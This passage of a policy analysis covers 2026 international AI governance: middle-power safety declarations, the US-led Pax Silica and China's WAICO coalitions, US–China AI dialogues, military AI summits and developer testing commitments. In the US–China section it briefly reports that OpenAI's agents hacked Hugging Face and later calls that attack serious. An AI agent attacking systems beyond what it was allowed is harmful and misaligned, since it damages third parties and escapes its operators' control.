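Canada's record also counts against the idea. In February 2025 it signed the Paris summit's statement on AI, which the United States had refused to sign, while trying to talk Trump out of new tariffs. It evidently didn't need trade talks to collapse before it would sign an AI text without the United States. Nineteen other countries also signed the Paris Call in September, most of them without a comparable dispute. Domestic reasons may be enough to explain Canada's decision. BetaKit points out that Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, two of Canada's best-known AI scientists, had been asking for measures like those in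 the Call, and both Bengio's organisation LawZero and the Canadian developer Cohere signed it.

No Canadian official is known to have said that the dispute made signing easier. The dispute may have removed a reason for caution, but Canada would probably have signed anyway.

Canada has also proposed a "technology stability board". The name recalls the Financial Stability Board, which the G20 set up in 2009 after the financial crisis and which Carney chaired from 2011 to 2018. Its members are finance ministries, central banks and regulators, including American and Chinese ones. They agree on standards that have no legal force, carry them out through their own laws and review one another's progress. Judging by the name and his career, Carney may want a copy of it for AI. Such a board would need no treaty and could start sooner than the institution in the Call for Control, but it would depend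 on the great powers from the first day. When the Financial Stability Board was set up, governments had just paid to rescue their banks and wanted to avoid doing so again. The United States and China have had no similar shared experience with AI so far.

### Britain and the G20

Britain did not sign the Call for Control, despite pressure at home to do so, as Wingate (2026) reported in *Burnham urged to back international call for tougher AI rules*. The government is not known to have given an official reason, whereas it explained its refusal to sign the Paris summit's statement in February 2025. In the same week as the Call, the prime minister, Andy Burnham, said that he wanted to broker a global AI agreement during Britain's presidency of the G20 in 2027.

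Several explanations are possible, but all are guesses. Burnham may have thought a broker should not sign one group's text beforehand, particularly if he needs Trump and Xi to accept him. He may have wanted to avoid annoying Washington, which had suspended its technology deal with Britain the previous December over trade. He may have disliked the idea of a new UN institution. Or his government, in office only since July, may not have decided in time.

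Burnham's conduct in November only slightly narrows the possible explanations. He joined the Paris meeting, and 10 Downing Street's *PM call with President Macron of France* (2026), published that afternoon, records that he thanked Macron for his work on international cooperation but does not mention a signature. Britain appeared on the Dutch list the next morning. If Burnham had wanted to avoid every group text before 2027, he would presumably have kept Britain off the Paris Call too. But the Call does not include a UN institution, and an American cabinet member was at the meeting, so Britain's late signature is compatible with both a dislike of the UN proposal and caution towards Washington.

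Japan behaved in much the same way. It was absent in September and from the first Paris list, but appeared on the second. According to Libnanews, its prime minister, Sanae Takaichi, stressed cooperation on assessing risks after the meeting and said that states could take different approaches to monitoring models. The Paris text gives states wide latitude to choose their own approach to monitoring.

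On 30 November Burnham told a committee of MPs what he wanted from the G20. The plan, which 10 Downing Street's *Prime Minister Andy Burnham* sets out, is a "Manchester Compact" with four guardrails:

- people can tell when an AI system is going wrong and step in;
- developers are open about risks and quick to report incidents;
- independent experts can check how developers manage those risks;
- the public can be confident that AI serves purposes such as science and medicine and stays out of the hands of bad actors.

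The first three are close to what the Call's signatories had asked for in September, so Britain is less likely to have stayed away because it disagreed about safety. The UN institution is again the obvious omission.

The issue had become more urgent by then. Burnham had just received a letter from Britain's AI Security Institute. In a passage reproduced in Byrne (2026), *Today’s AI debate with Andy Burnham*, the institute wrote that companies were using AI to build their next models, that there was evidence this was speeding up development, and that how far the process would go was highly uncertain. The institute also warned that there was no reliable evidence that current safety techniques would be adequate for much more capable systems, according to The Straits Times' *Britain’s Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action*. Burnham also cited evidence that AI had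 assisted an attack that forced services at Britain's work and pensions ministry offline the week before.

The British plan starts with technical work and leaves the political text for later. The institute will publish details of proposed standards before the G20 meets in Miami under the American presidency, and Britain is offering the institute's expertise to other countries in the meantime. The compact would come at the leaders' summit in November 2027. Burnham conceded that the world could not wait that long to act, so the plan depends largely on whether governments adopt the standards before they agree on anything else.

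The United States and China, whose companies build most frontier models, signed neither declaration, but both are members of the G20. The group works by consensus, so either of them can block or weaken a text. Judging by the lists of 21 September and 10 November, eight of the G20's nineteen countries had signed at least one of the declarations: Australia, Britain, Canada, France, Germany, Japan, South Africa and Türkiye. Burnham also needs the other eleven, which include Russia, India, Brazil and Saudi Arabia as well as the United States and China.

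## Coalitions led by Washington and Beijing

While middle powers were drafting their calls for control, the United States and China were each recruiting members for an AI coalition. The American coalition, Pax Silica, deals mainly with supply chains, while China's World AI Cooperation Organization (WAICO) focuses mainly on spreading the technology to developing countries. Both coalitions matter for the order of safety agreements because a great power may treat membership as a sign of loyalty. Australia, Singapore and the United Arab Emirates signed the Call for Control in September and Pax Silica's San Francisco Declaration in November, so they are useful cases for studying whether a country that signs a safety text has to reassure Washington.

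### Pax Silica and the San Francisco Declaration

Eight countries besides the United States attended the launch of Pax Silica in Washington in December 2025. According to KBS World's *Pax Silica*, Australia, Britain, Israel, Japan, Singapore and South Korea signed the founding declaration with the United States, but the UAE and the Netherlands did not. The signatories promised to keep the AI industry reliably supplied, to reduce dependencies that others could exploit, and to protect private investment from dumping and overproduction.

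The UAE joined Pax Silica in early 2026. India joined in February on the sidelines of the AI summit in New Delhi, as Lokmat Times reported. The EU followed in June, although France had initially opposed this, according to Brookings. ITIF's *Pax Silica Timeline* (2026) counts 25 signatories by August. In June, 35 countries signed a separate AI Opportunity Statement, which MLex's *US publishes list of nations signing Pax Silica AI declaration* (2026) summarises as a commitment to pro-growth policies over strict regulation of AI.

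The ten states that signed the San Francisco Declaration on 15 November were the seven founders plus India, Qatar and the UAE. They agreed on definitions of the "sensitive technologies" and "critical infrastructure" they want to protect. In the text printed by Tulsa Today, sensitive technologies are goods, software, materials and knowledge that AI supply chains need and that could give "hostile actors" a military or intelligence advantage, give others undue economic leverage over the signatories, or pose a significant security risk if misused. Critical infrastructure includes ports, energy and communications networks, and the digital platforms that coordinate them.

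The signatories also stressed cooperation in enforcing their own rules against undue access to these things. They did not list specific technologies or agree on a new export control, so they could still disagree about whether a given chip or model counts. The five proposed working groups may settle such questions. They would cover pro-innovation policy, the use of AI in key sectors, supply chains, secure hubs for trade, and security and resilience. WAM's *Omran Sharaf participates in Pax Silica Founders Retreat in San Francisco* (2026) reports that governments discussed what the groups could deliver within six months.

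The declaration contains nothing on testing models, reporting incidents or limiting development. Its reference to "misuse" could in principle cover a dangerous model, since software counts as a sensitive technology. The security group might also address safety. At the San Francisco meeting, the UAE's representative, Omran Sharaf, discussed "end-to-end security" for advanced models with the president of CrowdStrike, a cybersecurity company. Protecting a model from theft helps safety but does not show what the model can do.

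It is unclear whether Germany, Sweden, the Netherlands and the European Commission have signed since. Jacob Helberg, the American official in charge of Pax Silica, told the Financial Times that he expected them to sign the following week, according to Anews, but there is no public report that they did. Euronews' *Trump's upgrade of US-led AI alliance runs into European resistance* (2026) appeared three days before the ceremony, so it can't show whether they signed later. The Standard's *Handshakes and the 'Silicon Curtain'*, an editorial published the week after the subsequent summit in Shenzhen, still gave the number of signatories as ten. They may have signed without publicity, since the Commission had signed the founding declaration in June and so had no objection in principle to an American-led text.

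### China's World AI Cooperation Organization

Premier Li Qiang proposed WAICO in 2025, and 29 countries signed its founding agreement in Shanghai on 16 July 2026. SESEC's *After the World Data Organization, China Unveils WAICO for Global AI Cooperation* lists 37 members soon afterwards, including Russia, Brazil, Indonesia, Malaysia, Vietnam and South Africa. None belongs to the G7 or the EU. La Verità's *La Cina vuole dettare le regole dell'intelligenza artificiale. L'Europa resta indietro* reports 38 members by November, and a Chinese spokesman said more would be welcome.

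The members have given WAICO three priorities: training people and sharing technology, matching countries that need AI systems with suppliers, and supporting the UN's work on AI. Xinhua's *29 countries sign agreement on establishing World AI Cooperation Organization* (2026) says the founding agreement aims to make AI "beneficial, safe and fair", but none of the three priorities involves testing models. A council will make WAICO's decisions and a secretariat will carry them out. Any state may join.

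The World AI Cooperation Organization is past the proposal stage but may not be fully in operation. China was the first state to ratify the agreement creating it, as Brasil de Fato's *China é o primeiro país a ratificar criação de Organização Mundial* (2026) reported on 9 November. Russia's government accepted the agreement later that month. *Россия стала соучредителем Всемирной организации сотрудничества в области ИИ*, from the Russian business site Klerk.ru, gives 26 November as the date when both the agreement and the Russian decree took effect, but the site may have confused the two.

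### What membership offers and what it asks

Pax Silica gives its members access to shared investment projects and some protection against Chinese economic pressure. In return, Washington wants them to take part in export controls and rely less on its adversaries for minerals, chips and models. Members can face further burdens after joining. Tseng (2026), in *Beijing Bristles As US, 9 Allies Sign AI Supply Chain Pact*, reports that on the day of the San Francisco signing, the US Commerce Department released a rule to stop Chinese companies from reaching advanced American chips through data centres in third countries. The ten governments had just promised to help one another with enforcement, and countries that host such data centres could lose Chinese customers.

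WAICO requires less of its members on paper. A poor country can hope for training, software and a voice in future standards without joining any country's export controls. SESEC asks whether members will in practice adopt standards written in China. Members could also become dependent on models that Beijing can withdraw. According to a Reuters report carried by TechCentral in August 2026, China was considering restricting foreign access to some of its leading models.

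The same report said that the US State Department had drafted a letter to the 35 signatories of the AI Opportunity Statement. Under the draft, a country could not combine Pax Silica with "duplicative initiatives whose expectations conflict with our own". An American official told Reuters the message was that "you can't have it both ways". Reuters could not establish when officials would send the letter or whether they would change it first. Brookings noted that the wording never mentions China and is broad enough to cover a project among middle powers.

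### The country in both coalitions

Kazakhstan, the country that alarmed Washington, signed the Pax Silica declaration on 25 June and joined WAICO three weeks later. RUSI's *Why Kazakhstan Joined Both the American and Chinese AI Initiatives* found in October that Kazakhstan was still the only state in both. The Astana Times' *Why Kazakhstan’s WAICO Membership Matters for Its AI Ambitions* (2026) also names Qatar as a founder of WAICO, which would make Qatar a second state in both, but Qatar is not on SESEC's list.

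Kazakhstan needs AI technology from both the United States and China. Its two national supercomputers run on American Nvidia chips, and it couldn't start the first until it received an American export licence. The American developer Firebird is involved in a planned $10 billion data centre complex. China supplies other parts of Kazakhstan's AI systems. Kazakhstan is also a founding member of WAICO, which gives it a chance to shape standards, and it has offered to host the organization's inaugural meeting.

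The reported American pressure has had little visible effect. bne IntelliNews' *US effort to pressure Central Asian states on AI development falling flat* (2026) described Kazakhstan and Uzbekistan as dismissive of it. On 2 October, a Kazakh company signed an initial data centre agreement with Firebird's local arm. Kazakhstan has critical minerals that the United States wants, so punishing it would hurt Washington too.

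The order may still have helped Kazakhstan. WAICO did not yet exist when Kazakhstan joined Pax Silica, so nobody could demand that it choose between them. Uzbekistan joined WAICO first and wants closer cooperation with the United States. If Washington adopts the rule in the draft letter, Uzbekistan would have to leave WAICO before it could join Pax Silica, while Kazakhstan would be trying to keep its existing membership. Expelling a member is usually harder than refusing an applicant, though American officials could do either.

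### Three countries that signed in September and November

The table covers selected countries. It uses the Finnish list of 21 September for the Call for Control, the lists of 9 and 10 November for the Paris Call, and the ten names announced in San Francisco. All dates are in 2026.

| Country | Call for Control | Paris Call | San Francisco Declaration |
|---|---|---|---|
| Australia | 21 September | Not listed | 15 November |
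| Singapore | 21 September | Not listed | 15 November |
| United Arab Emirates | 21 September | Not listed | 15 November |
| Britain | Not listed | By 10 November | 15 November |
| Japan | Not listed | By 10 November | 15 November |
| India | Not listed | Not listed | 15 November |
| South Korea | Not listed | Not listed | 15 November |
| Canada | 21 September | 9 November | Not listed |
| Netherlands | 21 September | 9 November | Expected, unconfirmed |
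| Germany | 21 September | Not listed | Expected, unconfirmed |
| France | Not listed | 9 November | Not listed |
| South Africa | 21 September | Not listed | Not listed |

No government appears on all three lists. The Netherlands would be the first if it signed the San Francisco text.

Australia had been in Pax Silica for nine months when Albanese signed the Call for Control in San Francisco. Within days, Australia agreed to a dialogue with China on AI safety and governance. It had dealt with the United States both before and after the Call, and reached its AI agreement with China last.

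Singapore followed nearly the same path. It was also a founder of Pax Silica. It signed in September and November and then turned to Beijing, where Prime Minister Lawrence Wong was interested in practical uses of AI in healthcare and manufacturing. Chatham House treats Singapore as a model of hedging, or buying from several suppliers to avoid depending on any one. On that view, Singapore would probably have wanted links with all sides whatever Washington thought of the Call.

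The UAE was more cautious at first and attended the launch of Pax Silica without signing. It already had a large stake in American AI, because it and the US had announced a five-gigawatt data centre campus in Abu Dhabi during Trump's visit in 2025. The UAE joined Pax Silica early in 2026, and a joint working group on AI first met in April, according to The National. The National's *At the US Institute of Peace, the US announced new initiatives* (2026) reported that Helberg promised in June to reaffirm "how much we value our bilateral relationship with the UAE". The UAE then signed the Call and, in November, the San Francisco Declaration.

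Beijing responded mildly to the San Francisco signatories. Asked about the declaration on 16 November, the foreign ministry spokeswoman Mao Ning said that AI was a shared asset of humanity and that countries should not form "exclusive groupings". She made no threats and did not single out any of the ten, although Beijing is "bristling" in the headline on Tseng's article. Chinese leaders met Albanese and Wong within days. China could have done more, since it is the dominant refiner of 19 out of 20 strategic minerals, according to International Energy Agency figures cited by The Standard. It may have wanted to keep these countries talking, or to avoid a quarrel while it was hosting the Shenzhen summit.

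### Whether Washington needed reassurance

There is no record of American retaliation against Australia, Singapore or the UAE for signing the Call. The San Francisco Declaration came eight weeks later, so it could have reassured Washington in the meantime only if American officials already expected the three to sign it. Six of the nine countries that joined the United States in San Francisco had not signed the Call, so they had no need to repair relations over it. Germany, the Netherlands and the European Commission had signed the Call but did not sign the declaration on the day. If governments had been using the declaration to repair relations, one would expect these three to have been among the keenest to sign.

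A more plausible version is that the earlier commitments reassured Washington. All three countries had joined Pax Silica months before the Call, so they had signed with their partner first, as in the signalling example. If this protected them, signatories of the Call outside the American coalition should have fared worse. South Africa is the closest case to a test. It signed the Call, belongs to WAICO and did not sign the AI Opportunity Statement, yet there is no known American threat against it over the Call. However, it had enough other disputes with Washington that a grievance over the Call might have gone unnoticed.

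The texts support the view that supply chains and model safety are separate subjects, which may be why nobody needed reassuring. No American official seems to have publicly connected the Call with Pax Silica. The three governments apparently saw no conflict either, since they signed five weeks after Reuters reported the draft letter about "duplicative initiatives". But the subjects overlap in the AI Opportunity Statement. A government that prefers growth to strict regulation will find it awkward to impose the mandatory testing that the Call's signatories asked for.

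That awkwardness has not mattered so far because the Call does not require anyone to legislate, which may be the main reason Washington let it pass. The Trump administration has been much more hostile to actual regulation, as Vance's Paris speech showed. WAICO also requires little of its members, but American officials responded to it with a draft ultimatum, presumably because China leads it.

The simplest explanation is that the Call was harmless and had no Chinese connection. The alternative, that governments wanted to reassure Washington, requires Washington to have been worried about the Call, and nobody has documented such a worry. Internal records could supply that evidence if they showed that American officials had complained about the Call, or that a cabinet had approved the San Francisco text to answer them. If a cabinet had decided on San Francisco before September, the Call could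 not have been the reason. Australia has released a ministerial brief about its talks with Anthropic, so a similar document on Pax Silica may eventually appear.

The working group on pro-innovation policy may provide evidence sooner. If the United States uses it to press Australia or Singapore to give up mandatory testing, the two subjects were never really separate. If the group leaves testing alone even after a member makes it mandatory by law, the weakness of the Call cannot be why Washington stayed calm.

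## US–China talks and the military AI summits

In September 2026, weeks after Reuters reported the American draft letter against joining rival AI coalitions, the United States agreed to an AI dialogue with China. The two governments have published no joint text that limits what either may build or deploy. Most of what the public knows about their talks comes from readouts (each government's own summary of a meeting) and from what officials told interviewers afterwards. Middle powers have run their own conferences on AI in warfare. The United States and China both endorsed the outcome of the first conference in 2023, but neither endorsed the outcome of the latest one in 2026.

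### From Geneva to Washington

Joe Biden and Xi Jinping agreed in November 2023 that their officials should talk about AI, and the officials met in Geneva on 14 May 2024. They issued no joint statement. The White House called the exchange candid and constructive and said the Americans had raised concerns about the misuse of AI, including by China. The Chinese foreign ministry said its delegation had objected to American restrictions on Chinese AI and wanted the UN to be the main forum for governing the technology. The two sides did not hold a second round of talks before Biden left office.

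Biden and Xi achieved more themselves when they met in Lima on 16 November 2024. They agreed that humans must keep control over the decision to use nuclear weapons, and both governments put this in their readouts. The agreement is still the closest thing the two countries have to a shared rule on military AI. It covers only the decision, not the warning and intelligence systems that a president would rely on when making it. Neither country is known to have wanted a machine to make that decision, so both probably gave up little by agreeing.

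Donald Trump and Xi met three times in 2026. Their first summit, in Beijing in May, led to a Board of Trade for negotiating tariff cuts, but its results on AI are unclear. The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger* lists better communication about AI risks among the combined results of the May and September summits. A Chinese commentary, Huxiu's *中美AI具体谈了什么？* (2026), treats the AI item in Beijing's September list of results as new, so the May summit probably produced no comparable written commitment.

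On 21 September, ABC News' *Bessent* (2026) reported that the United States was proposing a channel for the two governments to notify each other of AI incidents that could threaten national security. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent and the Chinese vice-premier, He Lifeng, had discussed AI in New York the day before. China Daily's *Chinese, US teams hold dialogues on AI related issues* (2026) reported that they did so during consultations on economic and trade issues. Assigning AI to the trade negotiators meant that the people discussing it had direct access to both leaders, but it also exposed the subject to trade disputes, like the one that led Washington to suspend its technology deal with Britain.

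After the Washington summit, the White House published a fact sheet late on 25 September, and the Chinese foreign ministry published its own list of results the next day. Both give the same main points: a dialogue about the risks and benefits of AI, a channel for incidents, and another meeting by November. They use different names for the technology. Berkowitz (2026), in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, reports the American claim that both sides had agreed to say "super intelligence", Trump's preferred term. The Chinese foreign ministry kept using "artificial intelligence". CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026) reports that the governments also agreed to speed up work on military crisis communications.

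Some Chinese commentators connect the channel to a near-accident. Huxiu recounts a CNN report of 18 September that American special operations analysts had used a chatbot that spring to study a Chinese cargo ship. The chatbot wrongly identified the cargo as parts for nuclear weapons bound for Iran. Aircraft were already in the air for an operation to board the ship when a senior analyst rejected the finding and the military called off the operation. CNN had four sources, the Pentagon declined to comment, and a Chinese spokesperson claimed not to know about it. The talks in New York began two days after CNN's report, but neither government has linked the two, and American officials may have been preparing their proposal for much longer. OpenAI's agents had hacked Hugging Face in July, which was another reason to want such a channel.

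### Whether the incident channel works

There is no public evidence that the channel is operating. Bessent described it on 10 November in a speech to the National Committee on US–China Relations, an American non-profit. He said the two sides had agreed to establish a direct line for serious incidents and expected to exchange good practice in testing advanced models before release (The Straits Times, *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition*, 2026). VOA noted that he did not say whether the line was operational. After the Shenzhen summit on 19 November, The Straits Times wrote only that the governments had agreed in principle to explore such a mechanism and that its scope was unclear.

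The two governments also have to decide what counts as an incident. If each judges for itself, either can stay silent about an embarrassing accident by calling it minor. If they set a common threshold, each has to tell its rival something about what its models can do. Huxiu reports that China insists on equal treatment and doesn't want the United States to control the definition. The Hugging Face attack, for example, was plainly serious, but an American company's agents had attacked another company based in America, so it isn't obvious that the United States would have had to report it to China.

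Officials could settle some of this in the dialogue itself. The Taiwanese newspaper United Daily News reported in *中美人工智慧對話 登場* (2026) that the two sides had confirmed the next round for 27 November. As of 4 December, no public account of that meeting is known, so it may have taken place quietly or been postponed. Three days before the planned date, Abiri (2026) proposed in Caixin (*中美人工智能对话，下一步该谈什么*) that the two governments should next discuss what developers must do before releasing a system. That would bring the dialogue much closer to what the signatories of the Call for Control had asked for.

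### What the leaders agreed in Shenzhen

Trump and Xi met for about an hour on the sidelines of the Asia-Pacific Economic Cooperation (APEC) summit. Three later accounts of the meeting differed on what they had agreed about AI.

- **Xi, as reported by Xinhua on 19 November**: the two countries should communicate and coordinate more to guard against the safety risks of AI and ensure that it always remains under human control.
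- **Bessent, on the television channel CNBC on 20 November**: both presidents agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI, and that AI should not carry out major military actions autonomously.
- **Trump, at the White House on 20 November**: he and Xi would do "some joint guardrails, the two of us".

Global Times (2026), a Chinese state newspaper, carries the Xinhua account, which does not mention the military. Centrum.cz's *O životě a smrti nesmí rozhodovat algoritmus* reports that the foreign ministry's readout doesn't mention it either. Xi's words are broad enough to include weapons, so the Chinese account is compatible with Bessent's but doesn't confirm it. According to VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI*, no written statement released after the talks contained the military agreement.

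No published text sets out the joint guardrails. KJZZ's *Trump touts meeting with Xi and Putin but offers few results* (2026) reports that Trump gave no details of what they would be, when the governments would negotiate them or how they would apply. They were still a notable change for Trump, who in September had been reluctant to add guardrails because he wanted to preserve the American lead. Growing technology outages at home had since led him to replace the White House's cyber director, and these outages may have influenced the change more than anything Xi told him.

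Even Bessent's wording leaves the military promise uncertain. He referred in one sentence to "any military decisions" and in another only to "major" operations. If a general approved an attack and a swarm of drones then picked its own targets, a human would have been involved in launching the operation but not in the individual decisions to kill. That would satisfy the second version and arguably break the first. TechRadar's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* noted a week later that neither government had explained how the understanding would work or how anyone would monitor it.

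Kitsch Liao of the Atlantic Council, an American think tank, told VOA that China's army hopes to use AI to decide faster than its opponents, and that commanders under pressure could come to rely on a machine's recommendations. This is a reason to want clearer limits, because a person who has ten seconds to approve a recommendation is "involved" but may not be exercising much control.

| Meeting | In both governments' accounts | Only in the American account | Only in the Chinese account |
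|---|---|---|---|
| Geneva, May 2024 | Talks on AI risks | Concern about Chinese misuse of AI | Objection to American restrictions |
| Lima, November 2024 | Human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons | No major addition | No major addition |
| Beijing, May 2026 | No specific AI commitment known | None known | None known |
| Washington, September 2026 | AI dialogue and incident channel | Agreement to say "super intelligence" | No major addition |
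| Shenzhen, November 2026 | No common wording, though both refer to human control or involvement | Human involvement in military decisions, "joint guardrails" | Closer coordination on AI safety risks |

### The chip rule issued before Shenzhen

On 16 November, three days before the leaders met, the US Commerce Department issued its rule against Chinese use of advanced American chips through data centres abroad. If the safety talks had been part of a wider accommodation, the administration would probably have delayed the rule until after the summit. Beijing opposed the rule the next day and threatened countermeasures if Washington went ahead. Xi nevertheless welcomed Trump at the airport, which The Straits Times says he had never done for a foreign leader, and the Chinese readout of their meeting didn't mention chips.

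Some of the same people were also behind both the rule and the dialogue. Mint's *Trump, Xi Agreed on AI Curb in Military Action, Bessent Says*, a Bloomberg report, found that the Treasury and the National Security Council had directed and written the rule, although the Commerce Department issued it. Bessent's department was therefore restricting China's access to chips while he prepared to talk to China about safety. He saw no conflict between the two, arguing in The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* that keeping humans involved in major operations has "nothing to do with competition". He also said American companies had to stay ahead as a defence against dangerous Chinese models.

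A China Daily editorial of 12 November, four days before the rule, accused Washington of contradicting itself by calling for AI cooperation while restricting technology exports. But Beijing did not make ending those restrictions a condition for talks. Huxiu reported that US Trade Representative Jamieson Greer had said in September that chip controls were not on the agenda.

The rule's timing may also have had little to do with China policy. Jensen Huang had just resigned as head of Nvidia over his relationship with a suspected Chinese agent, and Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick was under scrutiny for his handling of chip exports, so the administration had a reason to look tough quickly, regardless of the summit. Either way, a middle power would be unwise to treat the dialogue as a sign that Washington has relaxed about Chinese access to American technology.

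### The military AI summits

Multilateral work on military AI began before the official US–China talks. The Netherlands and South Korea co-hosted the first summit on Responsible AI in the Military Domain (REAIM) in The Hague in February 2023. About 60 countries, including the United States and China, endorsed a call to action that committed them to little beyond further discussion. At the same summit, the United States presented its Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use of Artificial Intelligence and Autonomy. The declaration is a non-binding list of practices, such as testing systems thoroughly and keeping the ability to switch them off if they behave in unintended ways.

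South Korea hosted the second summit in September 2024. About 60 countries, including the United States, endorsed its Blueprint for Action, but China and about 30 other countries that attended did not. At the third summit, in A Coruña, Spain, in February 2026, only 35 of the 85 countries present endorsed a list of twenty principles, and neither the United States nor China was among them. The Dutch defence minister, Ruben Brekelmans, described the problem as a prisoner's dilemma, in which governments want responsible rules but fear limiting themselves when their adversaries may not.

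| Text | Support | United States | China |
|---|---|---|---|
| REAIM call to action, February 2023 | About 60 countries | Endorsed | Endorsed |
| Political Declaration, 2023 | 58 countries by late 2024 | Sponsor | Did not endorse |
| UN resolution on autonomous weapons, December 2023 | 152 for, 4 against, 11 abstentions | For | Abstained |
| REAIM Blueprint for Action, September 2024 | About 60 of some 90 countries present | Endorsed | Did not endorse |
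| UN resolution on military AI, December 2024 | 159 for, 2 against, 5 abstentions | For | For |
| UN resolution on autonomous weapons, December 2025 | 164 for, 6 against, 7 abstentions | Against | Abstained |
| REAIM principles, February 2026 | 35 of 85 countries present | Did not endorse | Did not endorse |

The share of attending countries that endorsed the summit's outcome fell from about two-thirds in Seoul to 41% in A Coruña. China refused to endorse the Seoul text in 2024, but most countries there still did, so its refusal can't by itself explain the fall. America's later change of position is a likelier cause, although some governments may also have disliked the A Coruña principles for being more detailed. No country is known to have suffered retaliation for endorsing any of these texts.

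At the UN General Assembly, by contrast, large majorities continued to support the resolutions even after the United States had turned against one of them. But these resolutions aren't binding, and voting for one demands less of a defence ministry than adopting principles for its own weapons. The first resolution on military AI, sponsored by the Netherlands and South Korea, mainly affirmed that international law applies and asked states for their views. These modest terms may explain why both the United States and China could vote for it.

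António Guterres wants a binding ban on autonomous weapons. Sputnik's *Trump, Xi Agree AI Should Not Be Allowed to Decide on Major* (2026) quotes him as saying in November that they were politically unacceptable. A ban would go well beyond the Shenzhen understanding as Bessent described it, which would let a weapon act autonomously as long as a human had approved the larger operation.

### Where the great powers found their words

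Human control appears in the summit texts, the UN debates and the US–China accounts. The nuclear version of the principle mostly spread from the great powers to the middle powers. The United States, Britain and France pledged in 2022 to keep humans in control of nuclear decisions. Washington put a similar clause in the first version of its Political Declaration in February 2023 and removed it from the version it released that November. In May 2024 an American official publicly asked China and Russia to make the same pledge. Negotiators for the Seoul summit also included the principle in their drafts. China declined to endorse the summit's Blueprint two months before Xi agreed to a nuclear pledge with Biden.

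Xi and Bessent could both draw on their own governments' earlier wording and did not need a middle power to supply it. A Chinese position paper of December 2021, fourteen months before the first REAIM summit, called for weapons systems to remain under human control, so Xi was repeating an established Chinese phrase when he told Trump that AI must always remain under human control. American policy on autonomous weapons has required "appropriate levels of human judgment" over the use of force since 2012, and Bessent spoke on 10 November of keeping "human judgment firmly in command".

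The overlap is closer in the civilian half of the dialogue. On 9 November, Bessent took part in Macron's Paris meeting, where governments and companies discussed evaluation and incident alerts. The next day he talked about exchanging test methods and alerts with China. But he had already proposed the incident channel in September, before the Call for Control appeared. American and British officials had also been testing models before their release since 2024, so he could have taken the idea of testing from his own government's institute.

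The two tracks therefore seem to have run mostly separately. Different ministries were in charge, and no American or Chinese official is known to have cited a REAIM text as the basis for a bilateral promise. Middle powers may still have had a less visible influence by keeping the subject on the agenda when the great powers weren't talking. Drafting records could show such influence, but neither government has released any. In a short reading guide, the Royal Australian Air Force writes that the low engagement of the United States and China at a recent military AI summit leaves middle powers with a strategic choice between developing rules among themselves, in the hope that the great powers return, and waiting for the great powers to agree on something first.

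### Whether the talks protect other countries or bypass them

A dialogue between Washington and Beijing could make it safer for other countries to deal with both. If the United States exchanges test methods with China, it will find it harder to treat an ally's similar exchange as disloyal, and more of its loyal allies may feel free to sign agreements with China. In the earlier signalling example, 80% of drifting countries and 20% of loyal ones signed with the rival. Suppose the talks raise the loyal share to 50%. Of 1,000 countries, 240 drifting and 350 loyal ones would then sign, and the probability that a signatory is drifting would fall from 63% to 41%, below the 50% at which the partner retaliates.

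Even if every drifting country signed too, suspicion would rise only to 46%. But this protection depends on enough loyal countries signing. With 80% of drifting countries still signing, at least 34% of loyal ones have to sign to keep suspicion at or below 50%, so a few cautious countries that sign first could still be punished before the rest follow.

Australia's agreement in November to an AI safety dialogue with China fits this argument. The United States had already set up such a dialogue itself, and no American objection is known. But Australia had also just signed the San Francisco Declaration, and its membership of the American coalition may have mattered more than the American precedent. Canada's experience is a warning that the United States may oppose its partners' deals with China even when it has made one itself. Trump and Xi agreed on a trade truce in October 2025, yet less than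 three months later Trump threatened Canada with 100% tariffs over a trade deal with China.

The opposite fear is that Washington and Beijing will settle the terms and present them to everyone else. Trump's phrase "the two of us" does little to ease that fear, and he has objected particularly to what he calls "globalist regulation" of AI, which a bilateral deal would avoid. If the two governments agreed on how to test a model before release, their method could become the standard that every other country has to use, since their companies build most frontier models. Smaller states changed the superpowers' draft of the nuclear non-proliferation treaty because the superpowers needed their votes and signatures, which a bilateral agreement on AI guardrails would not require.

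China has officially rejected this idea. On 28 September a journalist asked the foreign ministry spokesman Guo Jiakun whether the new mechanism could serve as a framework for global AI governance, and whether China was moving towards the narrower American approach. Sputnik's Chinese service reported Guo's answer that China had always wanted the UN to be the main channel and was also willing to talk to the United States. Beijing has good reason to maintain both positions, because it has presented itself to the members of its own AI organisation as a defender of developing countries. But the answer required no concession from China and doesn't rule out a private bargain.

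For now, there is very little that anyone could impose. Sun Chenghao of Tsinghua University told The Straits Times that the measure of success would be whether the leaders' agreements turned into working arrangements. Middle powers have at least as much interest in that outcome as the great powers. An alert that prevents a military misunderstanding between the United States and China would also protect their neighbours, including those that had no part in designing it.

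The leaders' next opportunity is the G20 summit in Miami on 14–15 December. Trump told Fox News that Xi would be there (Argumenty i Fakty, *Трамп заявил, что Си Цзиньпин посетит саммит G20 в Майами*, 2026), but on 4 December he told reporters more cautiously that he expected China to be represented (Sputnik Türkiye, *Trump*, 2026). In July, *G20 summit in Miami perfect 'backdrop for Trump-Xi meeting'* (Patrick, 2026) reported that American officials were cutting back the group's agenda and regarded the summit as a setting for the two presidents to meet. If Trump and Xi announce written guardrails there, the other G20 members will be present but may have had no say in the text. Burnham would then have to decide whether to build his 2027 compact around that text.

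## Agreements between AI companies and governments

The G20's members can agree on how to test an AI model, but in most countries a government needs the developer's permission to test one before release. Companies have given that permission in two ways: by signing the same document as other companies, and by negotiating with one government at a time. Anthropic has done both since 2023, though the US government can still override its promises to other governments.

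### Common texts and separate negotiations

At Bletchley in November 2023, eight companies agreed to "deepen" access to their models before release, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *AI Seoul Summit*. In late April 2024, Politico reported that three of four major developers had not yet given the British institute the access they had promised, according to Computer Weekly's *AI Seoul Summit 16 AI firms make voluntary safety commitments*.

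The number of companies doubled to sixteen at the Seoul summit the following month. According to the UK government, the companies, including Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and Microsoft, promised to set risk thresholds, adopt accountable governance and be publicly transparent about their approach to safety. The UK government's *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024) records that more organisations had joined by February 2025. But the commitments did not give any institute the right to see a particular model.

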